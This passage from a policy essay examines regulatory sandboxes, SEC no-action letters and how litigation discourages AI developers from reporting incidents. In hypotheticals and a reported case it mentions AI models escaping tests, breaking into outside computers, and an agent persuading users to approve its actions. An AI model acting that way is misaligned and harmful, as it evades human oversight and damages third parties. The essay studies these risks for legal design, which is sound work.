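The FDA ran a comparable experiment with medical software. In 2017 it chose nine companies, including Apple, Samsung and Roche, for a pilot called precertification. The FDA would examine how each company designed, tested and monitored its software, and companies that passed could bring lower-risk products to market with a shorter review or none. The participants let FDA staff examine their development practices.

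When the FDA ended the pilot in 2022, it concluded that fast-changing software might need a new approach to regulation, which Congress would have to authorise. Much of what the agency learned in those five years was that the law did not allow what it wanted to do. This was useful to know, but the agency's lawyers could perhaps have established it sooner.

One related idea did become law. In a 2019 discussion paper on AI, the FDA drew partly on precertification to suggest that manufacturers describe in advance how they expected a model to change and how they would test each change. In December 2022 Congress let the agency approve such plans, and a company can now make the changes in its approved plan without a new application each time. The precertification pilot deserves only part of the credit, because the FDA also learned about AI from ordinary product applications. A similar arrangement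 might have kept Upstart in the CFPB's programme, since the Bureau could have agreed in advance which new variables needed a full review.

The EU's AI Act provides for sandboxes in which a company tests a system under a plan agreed with a national authority. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith does not face fines under the Act, though it must still compensate anyone it harms. The authority has to write a report when a company leaves and send the AI Office an annual account of what it has learned, including any suggestions for revising the Act. These requirements are useful because they make officials record their findings.

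The Act originally gave each country until August 2026 to have a sandbox running, so it is too early to know whether these reports will influence any rules. Governments are supposed to give the authorities enough staff and money, but they may fall short, since Allen noted that many financial regulators underestimated what their own sandboxes would need. An authority without engineers could file every report on time and still mostly repeat what companies told it.

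| Programme | What the regulator learned | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| CFPB and Upstart | How an AI credit model compared with a conventional one | Apparently no rule |
| Utah and Doctronic | How often doctors agreed with AI renewals, and where its own agreement was weak | Stricter agreements, with the general law unchanged |
| FDA precertification | How companies develop software, and that it lacked the legal power to use the approach | Contributed to a 2019 proposal that Congress later took up |
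| EU sandboxes | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

### How to tell whether a regulator has learned

Utah could check Doctronic's figures by drawing its own random sample from the company's complete logs. Doctors independent of Doctronic would review those renewals using the patient's full medical record, without knowing what the AI had decided. They should also review renewals from ordinary clinics, mixed in so that they can't tell which is which, because doctors make mistakes too. To be reasonably confident that serious errors occur in fewer than one AI renewal in 1,000, they would have to review about 3,000 and find no serious errors.

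To test whether officials learn anything from the reports, Utah's Office could ask its staff to predict, before each one arrives, how often doctors will disagree with the AI, which drugs will cause trouble, and how many patients will ask for a human. Officials in a state with no pilot could make the same predictions from published research. If Utah's staff became clearly more accurate than the other group after a year, they would have learned something from the reports. If both groups did equally well, Utah would not have needed to trade forbearance for the reports.

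The dispute over medical records offers a way to test whether the information can improve a rule. Under option B, some patients will share their records and others will refuse, so reviewers could compare the two groups' error rates. But the groups would differ in other ways, since people without a regular doctor may be sicker or less likely to know their own history. To address this, the Office could randomly choose some patients whose records are available and have the AI decide each of their renewals twice, once with the record and once without. A doctor would make the final decision, so the test would put nobody at extra risk.

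If the record rarely changed the AI's decision, the state would have good grounds to allow renewals without one. If it often did, the Office should return to option A. The Office must report its findings and any recommended legislation to lawmakers before November 30 each year, and a recommendation based on such a result would show that the state had learned something it could use.

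## Do individual letters turn into general rules?

Utah has not changed its law on who may prescribe drugs, but any company planning a similar service can read Doctronic's published agreement and see which terms the state accepted. If enough companies copy them, those terms will work much like a rule, although no legislator has voted on them. Companies and their lawyers have used the SEC's letters in this way for decades.

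### How one company's letter guides others

In the late 1960s a single SEC division wrote about 5,000 no-action letters a year, according to *SEC No-Action Letters*, Lockhart's 1972 study based on the agency's files. Most went to people who wanted to sell shares without registering them. The answer usually depended on whether the holder had bought the shares as an investment or to resell them to the public, which staff judged partly by how long the holder had kept them. Staff seldom explained their reasoning. In a sample of 322 letters from April 1969, only seven discussed the legal questions in any detail.

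Outsiders learned very little from one such letter, but could tell from a few hundred roughly where the staff drew the line. Specialist lawyers therefore swapped copies privately and built up collections. Less experienced lawyers, who most needed the guidance, generally couldn't see these. The staff kept a better collection for themselves, a card file that summarised the facts and reasoning of the more significant cases.

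In October 1970 the SEC announced that it would make the letters public, but warned readers not to treat them as precedents binding on the Commission. Commercial publishers soon printed large numbers of them. Jenkins Law Library's research guide *Federal Securities Law* now directs readers to free copies on the SEC's website and to collections in the main legal databases.

Despite the warning, lawyers went on using letters as precedents, and the SEC encouraged them. A company that wants to leave a shareholder's proposal off the ballot must explain why, and the SEC's rule asks it to cite, if possible, recent authority "such as prior Division letters issued under the rule". A lawyer preparing such a request looks for a letter that allowed something similar and describes the client's situation in the same terms. Although no one has ordered it to, the client now has a reason to keep within the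 facts that staff approved for another company.

Investigators added to the pressure. Lockhart reported that SEC staff examining a large, questionable sale of shares were likely to ask why there was no letter on file. Brokers learned to insist on a letter in any doubtful case, so letters became nearly compulsory even though no law required them.

The letters were an unreliable basis for general rules, however. A staff attorney drafted each reply, and supervisors reversed the attorney's conclusion in 30% to 40% of cases. One of the two supervisors seldom explained why. Their review presumably caught many mistakes, but so much disagreement suggests that similar companies could easily have received different answers. An internal SEC study in 1969 had also found "troublesome inconsistency", though it described private lawyers' advice as even less consistent.

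Staff can also change their position from one year to the next. In early 2025 they issued a bulletin that made it easier for companies to get relief on shareholder proposals, and companies left many more proposals off the ballot that spring, according to ISS-Corporate's *Governance Proposals Dominate the 2026 Proxy Season* (2026).

### Do courts treat the letters as law?

In 1992 SEC staff told the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel that it could exclude a shareholder proposal opposing discrimination against gay employees, and that from then on companies could exclude proposals about employment policies even if these raised social issues. New York City's pension funds sued the SEC. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York held in *New York City Emp. Retirement System v. SEC* (1994) that the new position was a legislative rule, which the SEC could adopt only after inviting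 public comment.

An appeals court reversed that decision in 1995, reasoning that the letters create no binding legal relationship between those involved. Syfert's *New York City Employees' Ret. Sys. v. Sec. & Exch. Comm'n* cites later courts that have repeated this point. The funds could sue the company directly, so they had no right to a review of the agency's position. The SEC dropped the policy in 1998, this time after public comment. A reply to one restaurant chain had therefore set the policy for every listed company for about six years.

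The appeals court viewed the letters as informal advice, but other judges did not always treat them that way. In *Judicial Reliance on Regulatory Interpretations in SEC No-Action Letters*, Nagy (1998) found that judges had described the letters as everything from law to prosecutorial decisions. Many courts automatically accepted the staff's interpretation as if the full Commission had issued it, without analysing the regulation themselves. Nagy argued that courts should examine a letter's reasoning before relying on it. That would be difficult with letters like those Lockhart sampled, most of which contained no reasoning.

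Some courts have been more sceptical since. In 2008 the oil company Apache asked a Texas court to presume that any company with a no-action letter was right to exclude a proposal. The judge refused, treating such letters as persuasive but not binding, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2008).

### Why firms follow guidance that does not bind them

A letter can govern an industry's behaviour even if judges give it little weight. Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, studied this for the wider category of agency guidance. *Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo* (2018) defines guidance as general statements, short of binding regulations, about how an agency plans to use its discretion or interpret the law. For *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, Parrillo interviewed 135 officials, industry lawyers, executives, advocacy group staff and others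 across eight areas of regulation.

Parrillo concluded that complaints that guidance is binding in practice often had a real basis. A company that needs an agency's approval before it can sell a product has little reason to argue with the agency's stated preferences. A company that officials inspect regularly wants their goodwill. Even a company that expects to win a case may find the investigation too expensive. Many firms also employ compliance officers whose job is to keep the firm well within the rules.

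Officials often stuck to guidance without planning to impose rules by stealth. Making an exception for one firm takes staff time, and its competitors may complain of favouritism. The wish to treat companies equally is a good reason to publish letters, but it also makes officials reluctant to depart from them.

His interviews are good evidence of why people follow guidance, but not of how often they do. He also studied statements addressed to everyone, whereas a company can more easily argue that a letter to someone else doesn't apply to it. Still, frontier AI developers face several of the pressures he described. They deal with the same few officials repeatedly, and they may hesitate to release a model over the government's objections even when the testing is voluntary.

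### What happened when the SEC staff stopped answering

In November 2025, SEC staff stopped judging most requests to exclude shareholder proposals, citing a backlog after a long government shutdown and the large body of existing guidance. A company could still get a letter of no objection just by declaring that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion.

Until then, according to *The 2026 Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Experience and Takeaways for the 2027 Season* (Gerber and Gim, 2026), companies, investors and the firms that advise investors on voting had all accepted the staff's answer as settling the matter. Lawsuits were rare. If the letters had been the only thing restraining companies, exclusions should have risen sharply once the staff stopped checking them.

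Individual letters did not turn into general rules. The Society for Corporate Governance (2026) counted the requests and exclusions in both years. The last row of the table is a rough calculation from the Society's figures.

| | 2025 season | 2026 season |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to exclude a proposal | 355 | 227 |
| Share of proposals that companies challenged | 39% | 30% |
| Proposals excluded | 192 | 174 |
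| Excluded proposals as a share of all proposals | about 21% | about 23% |

Companies made far fewer requests but kept roughly the same share of proposals off the ballot. The Shareholder Rights Group, which sides with shareholders, also found a similar exclusion rate, according to Mayer Brown's *Shareholder Rights Group Report Recaps 2026 Shareholder Proposal Season* (2026).

Companies may have made fewer requests because decades of letters had taught them which proposals they could exclude, or because they were afraid of being sued without the staff's backing. About a third of the fall in requests was accidental. One shareholder, Chris Mueller, attracted 44 exclusion notices in 2025 and submitted nothing in 2026, according to *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions* (Holt, Purcell and Zagoroff, 2026), an analysis by staff of the voting adviser Glass Lewis. And 2025 is a poor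 baseline because the staff had just loosened their approach.

The figures also don't show a change in who lost out. John Chevedden, an individual investor who files many proposals, submitted about 45% of the proposals that companies excluded in 2026. Holt and colleagues found that his share of exclusion notices had nearly doubled, while the share aimed at asset managers, pension funds and similar investors fell by more than half. The mix of shareholders behind the proposals that reached a vote hardly changed. Companies seem to have avoided excluding proposals from shareholders who could afford to sue. SEC staff had considered proposals from pension funds and individuals under the same procedure, and that equal treatment weakened when the staff withdrew.

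Companies also told the agency less. They cited an average of 1.54 grounds for each exclusion, down from 1.95 the year before, and Gerber and Gim thought a few of the very short notices might look conclusory. Companies have little reason to argue their case thoroughly when the agency won't rule on it.

### Investors and judges take over

Six groups of shareholders sued, and three of the cases settled quickly. AT&T agreed to put a proposal on workforce data to a vote. Axon, which makes police equipment, agreed to disclose its political spending. Axon had sent the SEC a much more detailed justification than AT&T had, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Lawsuits Filed Under SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 No-Action Letter Process*, but it still settled.

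In the most informative case, New York State's pension fund submitted a shareholder proposal asking the retailer BJ's to report on the deforestation risks of its own-brand products. BJ's excluded the proposal as a matter of ordinary business, and SEC staff sent it a letter of no objection. In April 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts still granted an injunction against the exclusion, in *DiNapoli v. BJ's Wholesale Club Holdings, Inc* (Sorokin, 2026). The two sides had agreed that staff letters deserved only "minimal reliance", so the judge used older letters to Home Depot and Kroger only as examples of proposals that went into too much detail.

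Staff guidance still influenced the result. In 2015, an appeals court in another region held that companies could exclude a proposal on a major social issue if it touched the core of their business. SEC staff rejected that reading in a bulletin a few months later, and Sorokin found the bulletin more persuasive than the appeals court's majority. A month before Sorokin's ruling, Sooknanan (2026), in *As You Sow v. Chubb Limited*, refused an injunction against the insurer. With very few earlier cases available, the judge relied on the SEC's published interpretations because both sides had, and left open how much weight they should carry.

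In both cases, the court gave more weight to explanations written for everybody than to a letter to one company. Two rulings early in litigation are weak evidence, but they fit Nagy's argument that reasoning should matter more than the staff's conclusion.

Investors barely reacted when companies excluded proposals. Gerber and Gim looked at about 100 directors who chaired the responsible board committees at these companies. The vast majority won more than 90% of the vote, and most of the dozen who fell below 85% seemed to have lost votes over other complaints. ISS, another voting adviser, recommended against one director because the company had not explained its decision clearly, then reversed its advice when the company did.

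Investor groups did object to the change itself. In its *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (2026), the Council of Institutional Investors asked the agency to reverse the change. Two shareholder groups sued the SEC in March (Zinner, 2026, *Complaint Challenging Restrictions on Shareholder Proposal Rights*). They argue that the change functions as a rule and so needed public comment, much as the pension funds had argued about the Cracker Barrel letter. The case was still pending when Holt and colleagues wrote.

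Since the staff stopped answering these requests altogether in August 2026, companies and shareholders have had to rely on a large collection of old letters. This may work for years for familiar kinds of proposals, but they have no recent answer to follow on a new subject.

### Guidance after withdrawal

An agency can withdraw guidance it regrets, but people will still know what it said. When the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, it objected to guidance in general and did not criticise any particular interpretation. The documents included its policy on no-action letters and two circulars on algorithms. One required lenders to give specific reasons for refusing an applicant credit, however complex the algorithm, and the other covered algorithmic scores in hiring.

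Lawyers on both sides expect the documents to remain useful, and their agreement is fairly convincing because their interests are opposed. The National Consumer Law Center, which advises lawyers who sue on behalf of consumers, argues that the statutes haven't changed, that a judge can still adopt the Bureau's analysis if it is persuasive, and that a later director could restore the documents as easily as this one withdrew them (NCLC 2025). Courts, including the Supreme Court in 2017, still occasionally cite a Federal Trade Commission commentary on credit reporting that lost its status in 2011. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), written for finance companies, warns that state examiners, plaintiffs and courts may have adopted the Bureau's positions, and that a future Bureau may revive them.

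A withdrawn no-action letter would probably have much less lasting effect. NCLC's argument depends on the analysis in the documents, and no-action letters often contain almost none, which leaves a plaintiff little reasoning to quote. The recipient loses the promise, but companies that copied the approved practice may continue it out of habit after the agency has changed its mind.

The Bureau did not withdraw everything. In April 2026, Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* listed a 2020 bulletin on companies that report their own violations as still active. But the Bureau dismissed concerns that companies had relied on the withdrawn documents, partly because these were only informal interpretations. That matters to a developer deciding whether to disclose something in return for an informal promise.

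### Should letters about AI be public?

Publishing an agency's letters lets competitors see what it has accepted, critics find its mistakes and staff check their own consistency. It also lets staff make policy for an industry without consulting anyone outside the agency except the company that applied. A confidential letter sets much less of a precedent, but the public learns nothing from the bargain. Secrecy doesn't remove precedent entirely either, since the lawyers who traded copies of unpublished letters in the 1960s had an advantage over everyone else.

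| Form | Who learns from it | Public comment | Main problem for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter published at once | Everyone | Usually none beforehand | Rivals may copy terms that suited a weaker model |
| Letter published after some years | Everyone, eventually | None | The model is probably no longer in use |
| Confidential letter | The agency, the company and perhaps its lawyers | None | Outsiders can't catch mistakes |
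| Formal rule | Everyone | Yes | Models may change before it takes effect |

AI products change quickly, which makes the choice harder. Suppose a regulator publishes a letter agreeing not to act against a developer whose AI agent runs code on customers' computers, as long as a person approves every action. Four rivals adopt the same safeguard. Six months later the developer releases a stronger model that is good at persuading people to click "approve". The letter covers only the facts in the original request, so the developer has lost its protection. But the rivals' lawyers may go on citing the letter as evidence that human approval is enough.

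If a regulator issued thousands of letters a year, lawyers could see a pattern and discount an odd result. A regulator dealing with about five frontier developers might write only a handful, and companies would probably read a great deal into each one. A mistake in one letter could shape the whole industry's practice, as the Cracker Barrel letter did.

Letters are faster than rules, though by less than it might seem. In Lockhart's sample, about half of the favourable replies took a month or less, and a fifth took more than two months. The SEC proposed Rule 144, which replaced many of those letters, in September 1970 and adopted it sixteen months later, in January 1972. That is quick for a regulation, but a developer may replace its model more than once in that time.

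A regulator could publish each letter promptly, along with the test results behind its decision. Relief would end if a new model scored above a stated level on those tests, and other companies could rely on the letter only if their own models scored below it. The regulator would also explain its reasons and invite comments for, say, 60 days after publication, and it would have to reply to them. Once it had given the same answer several times, it would have to propose a rule. Developers would disclose less if their test results were public, so the regulator might publish only the threshold and whether the model had passed. Outsiders would then have to trust the regulator's tests, but they could dispute the threshold.

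### How to find out whether letters act as rules

Researchers could now use the 2026 exclusions to test whether companies learned general rules from the letters. They could ask a panel of former SEC staff to judge all 174 exclusions under the letters and bulletins in force before November 2025, without knowing which company or shareholder was involved. Mixing in requests from 2025, which staff did answer, would show how accurately the panel reproduced the staff's decisions. If the panel would have allowed nearly all the 2026 exclusions, companies had learned the rules and could apply them unsupervised. If it would have refused a third of them, the letters had worked only while somebody enforced them.

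For AI, researchers could track what other developers do after a regulator publishes a letter. California already requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, so researchers could see what changed and when. The regulator could publish some letters immediately and others six months later, chosen at random. If rivals adopted the terms of the published letters during those six months but not those of the delayed ones, the letters would be working as general rules, and the regulator should have to invite public comment on them. With only a few letters a year, an answer could take several years, and researchers would need to include smaller developers and state programmes such as Utah's to get enough cases.

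## Does relief protect a developer from lawsuits?

A federal judge stopped BJ's from leaving the New York pension fund's proposal off the ballot, even though the company had a letter of no objection from SEC staff. The letter covered only what the staff would do. A developer that reports a failure in return for forbearance would be similarly exposed to lawsuits, and probably more so, because its opponents could use its written account of the failure against it.

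State attorneys general have sued OpenAI without waiting for federal agencies to act. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, among other claims. The state sought penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). It relied entirely on state law and disclaimed any federal claim, so a promise of forbearance from the FTC would have given OpenAI little or no defence. Eight states sued OpenAI together in October, as Phillips (2026) reported in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*.

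On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had "endangered the public" (ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026)). Bonta later wrote that the company had disregarded red flags and failed to keep its models secure (The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). A developer's own report that a model had escaped from a test would be strong evidence for such a claim.

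Injured people can sue for their losses, and shareholders can sue if the share price falls and they think the company misled them about the problem. Only legislation can take such claims away, as the RISE Act and SB 3444 would for some harms. Utah's agreement with Doctronic leaves them in place.

Officials also change. After the November elections, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised companies to assess their exposure in states with new attorneys general. The law firm expected the new Democratic majorities in Congress to demand documents from federal agencies and to look more closely at how frontier developers test their models. Those documents could include a developer's confidential report.

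### How a confidential report gets out

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial (discovery). A company that suspects a developer's model of breaking into its systems can sue and request all the developer's records of the incident, including its report to the regulator. An agency's promise of confidentiality does not bind the court. A judge may limit who sees a sensitive document, but will not usually withhold it from the plaintiff just because the developer also gave it to an agency.

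Agencies can't guarantee that their own copies will stay secret either. The Justice Department's antitrust division treats companies that confess to price-fixing much like confidential informants, but it will disclose who they are and what they said if a court orders it to, according to *Criminal Cartel Enforcement* (2011), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

A company that finds a serious failure often has lawyers investigate it, because attorney-client privilege lets the company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court. *Selective Waiver in the Era of Privilege Uncertainty* describes how a regulator that wants to read the lawyers' conclusions asks the company to waive the privilege and cooperate fully. In return, the regulator offers leniency and a confidentiality agreement.

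A company normally loses the privilege once it shows the material to an outsider. In 1978 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit made an exception for a company that had given documents to the SEC, ruling that it had given up its privilege only towards the SEC. This theory is known as selective waiver. The judges worried that companies would otherwise stop hiring independent lawyers to investigate them (Law Journal Newsletters, 2008).

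No other federal appeals court has agreed. Seven had rejected the theory by 2006, when the Tenth Circuit ruled against the telephone company Qwest. Qwest had signed agreements with federal agencies meant to preserve its privilege, but the judges found that these did little to stop the government from passing the documents on. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and therefore most of the frontier developers, joined the majority in 2012, according to Paul Hastings' *In re Pacific Pictures Corp* (2012). Supporters of selective waiver had argued that any other rule would discourage voluntary disclosure (Morgan Lewis' *Ninth Circuit Rejects “Selective Waiver” of Attorney-Client Privilege* (2012)).

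Disclosing findings orally instead of in writing may not preserve privilege. In a 2006 case about backdated stock options at the technology company Brocade, a federal court in California held that lawyers had waived the privilege by summarising their findings aloud to the government, as WilmerHale's *Privilege Standing Committee Update* reported. Two years later Congress adopted a rule of evidence on waiver that left out selective waiver. Emery, in *The Death of Selective Waiver*, expected this to end a three-decade campaign to make the theory national law. Under the rule, however, a company that discloses one privileged document to a federal agency generally keeps its privilege over others on the same subject, unless it has disclosed selectively in a misleading way.

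Privilege covers what a company tells its lawyers, not the underlying facts. A developer can therefore report what its model did and withhold its lawyers' analysis without losing the privilege. But the regulator then learns less about why the failure happened, which is often what it most needs to know.

Public records laws are a smaller risk. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, but the agency may withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it received from outside. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, this exemption has covered information that a company keeps private and gave the government on a promise of secrecy. The company no longer has to prove that release would harm it competitively. A description of how a developer trains its models easily fits this exemption. An account of a model attacking a stranger's computers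 is less clearly "commercial", so a requester could dispute the agency's decision to withhold it.

New York's AI safety law exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law. That keeps journalists and competitors from getting a report out of the state's files, but it doesn't stop a judge from ordering the developer to produce its own copy.

### Safety promises as evidence

Plaintiffs can also use a developer's public statements against it. Florida's suit against OpenAI relies partly on a state law against deceptive business practices. Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and reproduces posts assuring parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. It argues that these statements misled the public, citing alleged harms that include suicides the chatbot allegedly encouraged. California also accuses the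 company of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Arizona does too, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. The states still have to prove these allegations.

Florida's lawyers wrote that they had direct knowledge of OpenAI's public statements and alleged everything else "upon information and belief", the usual formula for claims a plaintiff cannot yet prove. A confidential incident report could provide that proof. Suppose a developer publishes a safety framework that promises to test every model for its ability to escape, skips one test, and admits this to a regulator in return for leniency. Even if the regulator forgives the violation, a state attorney general who obtains the report can sue for deception, using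 the admission as evidence that the developer broke its promise.

Laws that require developers to publish frameworks give plaintiffs more promises to sue over. WilmerHale advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell regulators and attorneys general. Some companies will respond by being more honest, which is the purpose of deception law. Others will publish fewer claims that could be proved false, since courts often dismiss vague boasts as ordinary advertising.

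### What lawsuits do to the discount

The earlier invented example of a skipped escape test left out lawsuits. The penalty was $40 million and the regulator had a 25% chance of catching a developer that stayed silent, so silence cost $10 million on average. Now suppose the model escaped and caused $100 million of damage to outside companies. If the developer stays silent, the companies have a 10% chance of tracing the damage to it, suing and winning. That chance rises to 60% if the developer reports, because the report may reach them.

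A developer that stays silent now expects to pay $20 million, half in penalties and half in damages. If it reports, it pays $60 million in damages even if the regulator forgives the whole penalty. Full forgiveness is the most the regulator can offer, and the developer still saves $40 million on average by staying silent.

One remedy is to keep the report confidential enough that the chance of paying damages stays at 20% or less. Another is to raise the penalty for a developer caught concealing the violation to at least $200 million. At $200 million, silence would cost $50 million in expected penalties plus $10 million in damages, the same as reporting. Lawmakers could also limit the damages a developer pays if it reports.

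| What the law does, besides forgiving the penalty | Average cost of silence | Average cost of reporting | Average paid to victims if the developer reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20 million | $60 million | $60 million, but it won't report |
| Holds the chance of a successful suit to 20% | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Holds the chance to 15% | $20 million | $15 million | $15 million |
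| Raises the penalty for concealment to $200 million | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Cuts a reporting developer's damages by two thirds | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |

Where the two costs are equal, the law would have to go slightly further. If the regulator also wanted to impose a penalty for the violation, it would have to keep the chance of a lawsuit below 20%. At 15%, the penalty could be up to $5 million.

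Reporting saves a developer money only if it adds less in expected damages than it avoids in penalties. Here the avoided penalty is worth $10 million, so reporting saves money only if it raises the chance of paying $100 million in damages by less than ten percentage points. If the damages were $1 billion, the limit would be one point. If nobody was hurt, there are no damages to pay, and forgiveness works as well as it did before. A regulator's promise is therefore worth more to a developer reporting a near miss than to one reporting a disaster.

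Weak detection makes both remedies much harder. If the regulator catches only 1% of violations, silence costs the developer $10.4 million. Confidentiality would then have to keep the chance of a suit to about 10.4%, barely above the chance if the developer said nothing, and the penalty for concealment would have to be $5 billion. Even the $200 million penalty far exceeds what American state laws allow, though the EU could impose it on a company with a turnover of about $6.7 billion.

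The example may slightly exaggerate the problem. A regulator that caught a silent developer would probably publicise the case, and the victims would then learn of it. That would push the cost of silence above $20 million and make reporting somewhat more attractive.

### What happened with price-fixing

Regulators have faced this problem with cartels for decades. The German airline Lufthansa told the authorities about an air cargo cartel and received full immunity from fines, but the rail company Deutsche Bahn then sued it for €1.76 billion. The other members' fines totaled €776 million. Bodnar, Fremerey and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Private Damage Claims on Cartel Activity*, asked whether Lufthansa would have come forward if it had expected the suit.

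American cartel members faced a harsher version, because victims can claim treble damages, three times their loss. Liability is also joint and several, so one member may have to pay for the harm all of them did. In 2004 Congress tried to make confession more attractive with the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act (ACPERA). Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a company with a leniency agreement owes victims only their actual loss on its own sales. If four equal companies together cause $120 million of harm, one that confesses can owe $30 million instead of up to $360 million.

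To qualify for the cap on damages, the confessing company must give the victims a full account of every relevant fact it knows and all the relevant documents it has, wherever they are, and help them question its staff. A court then decides whether it cooperated enough. Congress chose disclosure to victims over confidentiality. Victims may recover less from this company, but they get evidence they can use against the others. The cap does not apply when a state sues over its own losses.

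The law seems to have prompted few additional leniency applications. GAO counted 78 in the six years before it and 81 in the six years after. Most defence lawyers GAO interviewed thought the cap had made a slight difference to their clients, who cared more about prison and corporate fines. Victims' lawyers were more positive, and most said the cooperation had strengthened their cases.

The count probably misses a change in what applicants reported. After 2004, nearly twice as many successful applicants revealed cartels that prosecutors had not known about. But the act that introduced the cap also raised the maximum corporate fine from $10 million to $100 million and the maximum prison term from three years to ten, and other countries were adopting leniency programmes. GAO could not separate the cap's effect from that of these other changes.

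Competition Policy International's *Why ACPERA Isn't Working and How to Fix It* (2019) attributed the law's limited effect to its timing. A company learns whether it qualifies for the damages cap only after a trial has settled liability and damages, years after it had to decide whether to confess. Skadden's *To Catch a Conspiracy* (2020) also judged the law's effect to be limited, though Congress made the law permanent that year. An AI developer would likewise put less weight on a promise that a judge might later withdraw.

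A 2014 EU directive did the reverse by making it easier for cartel victims to sue. In *The future of leniency programmes*, a paper for the OECD, Lapenta (2023) found that leniency applications in the organisation's mostly rich member countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021. Most of the nine European countries examined received fewer applications after the change, but in some the decline began earlier, and applications fell similarly in the United States without new rules on damages. Lapenta concluded that the data cannot show that damages suits caused the decline.

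Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of damages claims, though with small stakes. Bodnar and colleagues had groups of three play rival sellers who could agree on prices and then report the agreement. In groups that could exchange only price proposals, members reported 46% of the time without damages claims and 30% with them. In groups that could chat freely, reporting fell from 10% to zero with damages claims, a drop that Bodnar and colleagues did not consider statistically significant. But fewer cartels formed with damages claims, so on balance the claims did some good.

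Brisset and Peterlé (2025), in *Impact of Leniency Programs and Follow-on Damages on Cartel Deterrence*, ran a similar game in which each of 118 participants faced the same rival for at least 20 rounds. The table gives their results.

| Who pays the victims | Members who reported | Rounds with a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% | 27% |
| Each member, including the one that reported | 11% | 48% |
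| Only the member that did not report | 13% | 59% |
| A public fund, on behalf of the member that reported | 18% | 35% |

In this experiment, damages claims produced more cartels. Brisset and Peterlé suggest that players trusted each other more when neither had much to gain by reporting. The differences in reporting were significant in their regressions but not in simpler tests. The two experiments also had conflicting results on whether making the other cartel members pay the damages restores the incentive to report. Both found less reporting when the reporter had to pay. This result is the most relevant to a single developer, which has no partners to trust or betray.

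Lai (2023), in *Antitrust Rights of Action and Leniency Programs*, objects that private suits do not always discourage confession. In Lai's model, the effect depends on which suits lawmakers encourage. If victims can uncover a cartel and sue without waiting for the authorities, silence becomes riskier. The same is true in the invented example. If the victims had a 60% chance of winning whether or not the developer reported, silence would cost the developer $70 million and reporting $60 million. Lawmakers could therefore make it easier to sue developers that hid an incident, but not those that reported one.

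The evidence suggests that damages suits reduce reporting, but nobody knows by how much. These suits may matter more for AI developers than for cartels. Executives who fix prices fear prison, and leniency removes that threat completely. A developer whose model misbehaves unexpectedly has little criminal exposure, so private damages would make up more of what it stands to lose, and a regulator can't waive them.

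### What victims lose

Capping damages limits the compensation victims can recover from developers, and immunity eliminates it. Secrecy leaves victims' claims intact but may make them impossible to win. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from NTIA, the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications, noted that people harmed by an AI system may struggle to prove, or even recognise, that AI was involved. Disclosure can help them trace the cause and decide whether to sue. Some commenters told the agency they doubted that AI companies should have any safe harbor for harm, though a number supported one for researchers who test AI systems in good faith.

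A report that a regulator keeps sealed would be useless to most victims. The organisations that Anthropic contacted in July had not noticed the break-ins, and without that contact they might never have known they had grounds to sue.

Even so, victims as a group may do better with some protection for reports than with none. In the invented example, they recover $10 million on average if the developer stays silent. If confidentiality persuades it to report and keeps the chance of a successful suit just under 20%, they recover almost $20 million, and the regulator can prevent the same harm to others. Blanket immunity would leave them with nothing. A heavy penalty for concealment would give them $60 million. Where regulators detect enough violations for such a penalty to work, victims therefore have good reason to oppose any protection for reports.

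A public fund could compensate people harmed by an AI system without making the reporting developer pay. The SEC already uses penalties from companies that break securities law to compensate the investors they harmed, and a study that Lapenta cites found this more effective than private suits. In frontier AI, the fund might often be empty, because developers that report would pay little into it and regulators have so far caught few that did not report.

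### Protecting the report but not the facts

Lawmakers could instead protect only the report and leave all other evidence open to victims. EU courts may not order anyone to hand over the statement a company makes when it applies for leniency, but victims can still seek documents that existed before the application. Similarly, under a 2005 American law, a hospital's analysis of a medical error is privileged when the hospital sends it to a recognised patient safety organisation, but the patient's medical record is not.

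For AI, a court would refuse to admit the incident report or any analysis the developer wrote for it. Victims could still demand the model's logs, the engineers' emails and the test results, and could question staff under oath. Attaching old emails to the report would not protect them, since the developer would still have to produce the originals. The law would need a clear rule for documents with two purposes, such as an internal review that managers commissioned to fix the problem and later sent to the regulator.

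This would remove much of the legal risk of reporting, because a candid explanation of the causes is often the most damaging document a company has. Regulators could then ask for that explanation without making developers supply evidence for lawsuits against them. But it helps only victims who know the incident harmed them, since others won't ask for the logs.

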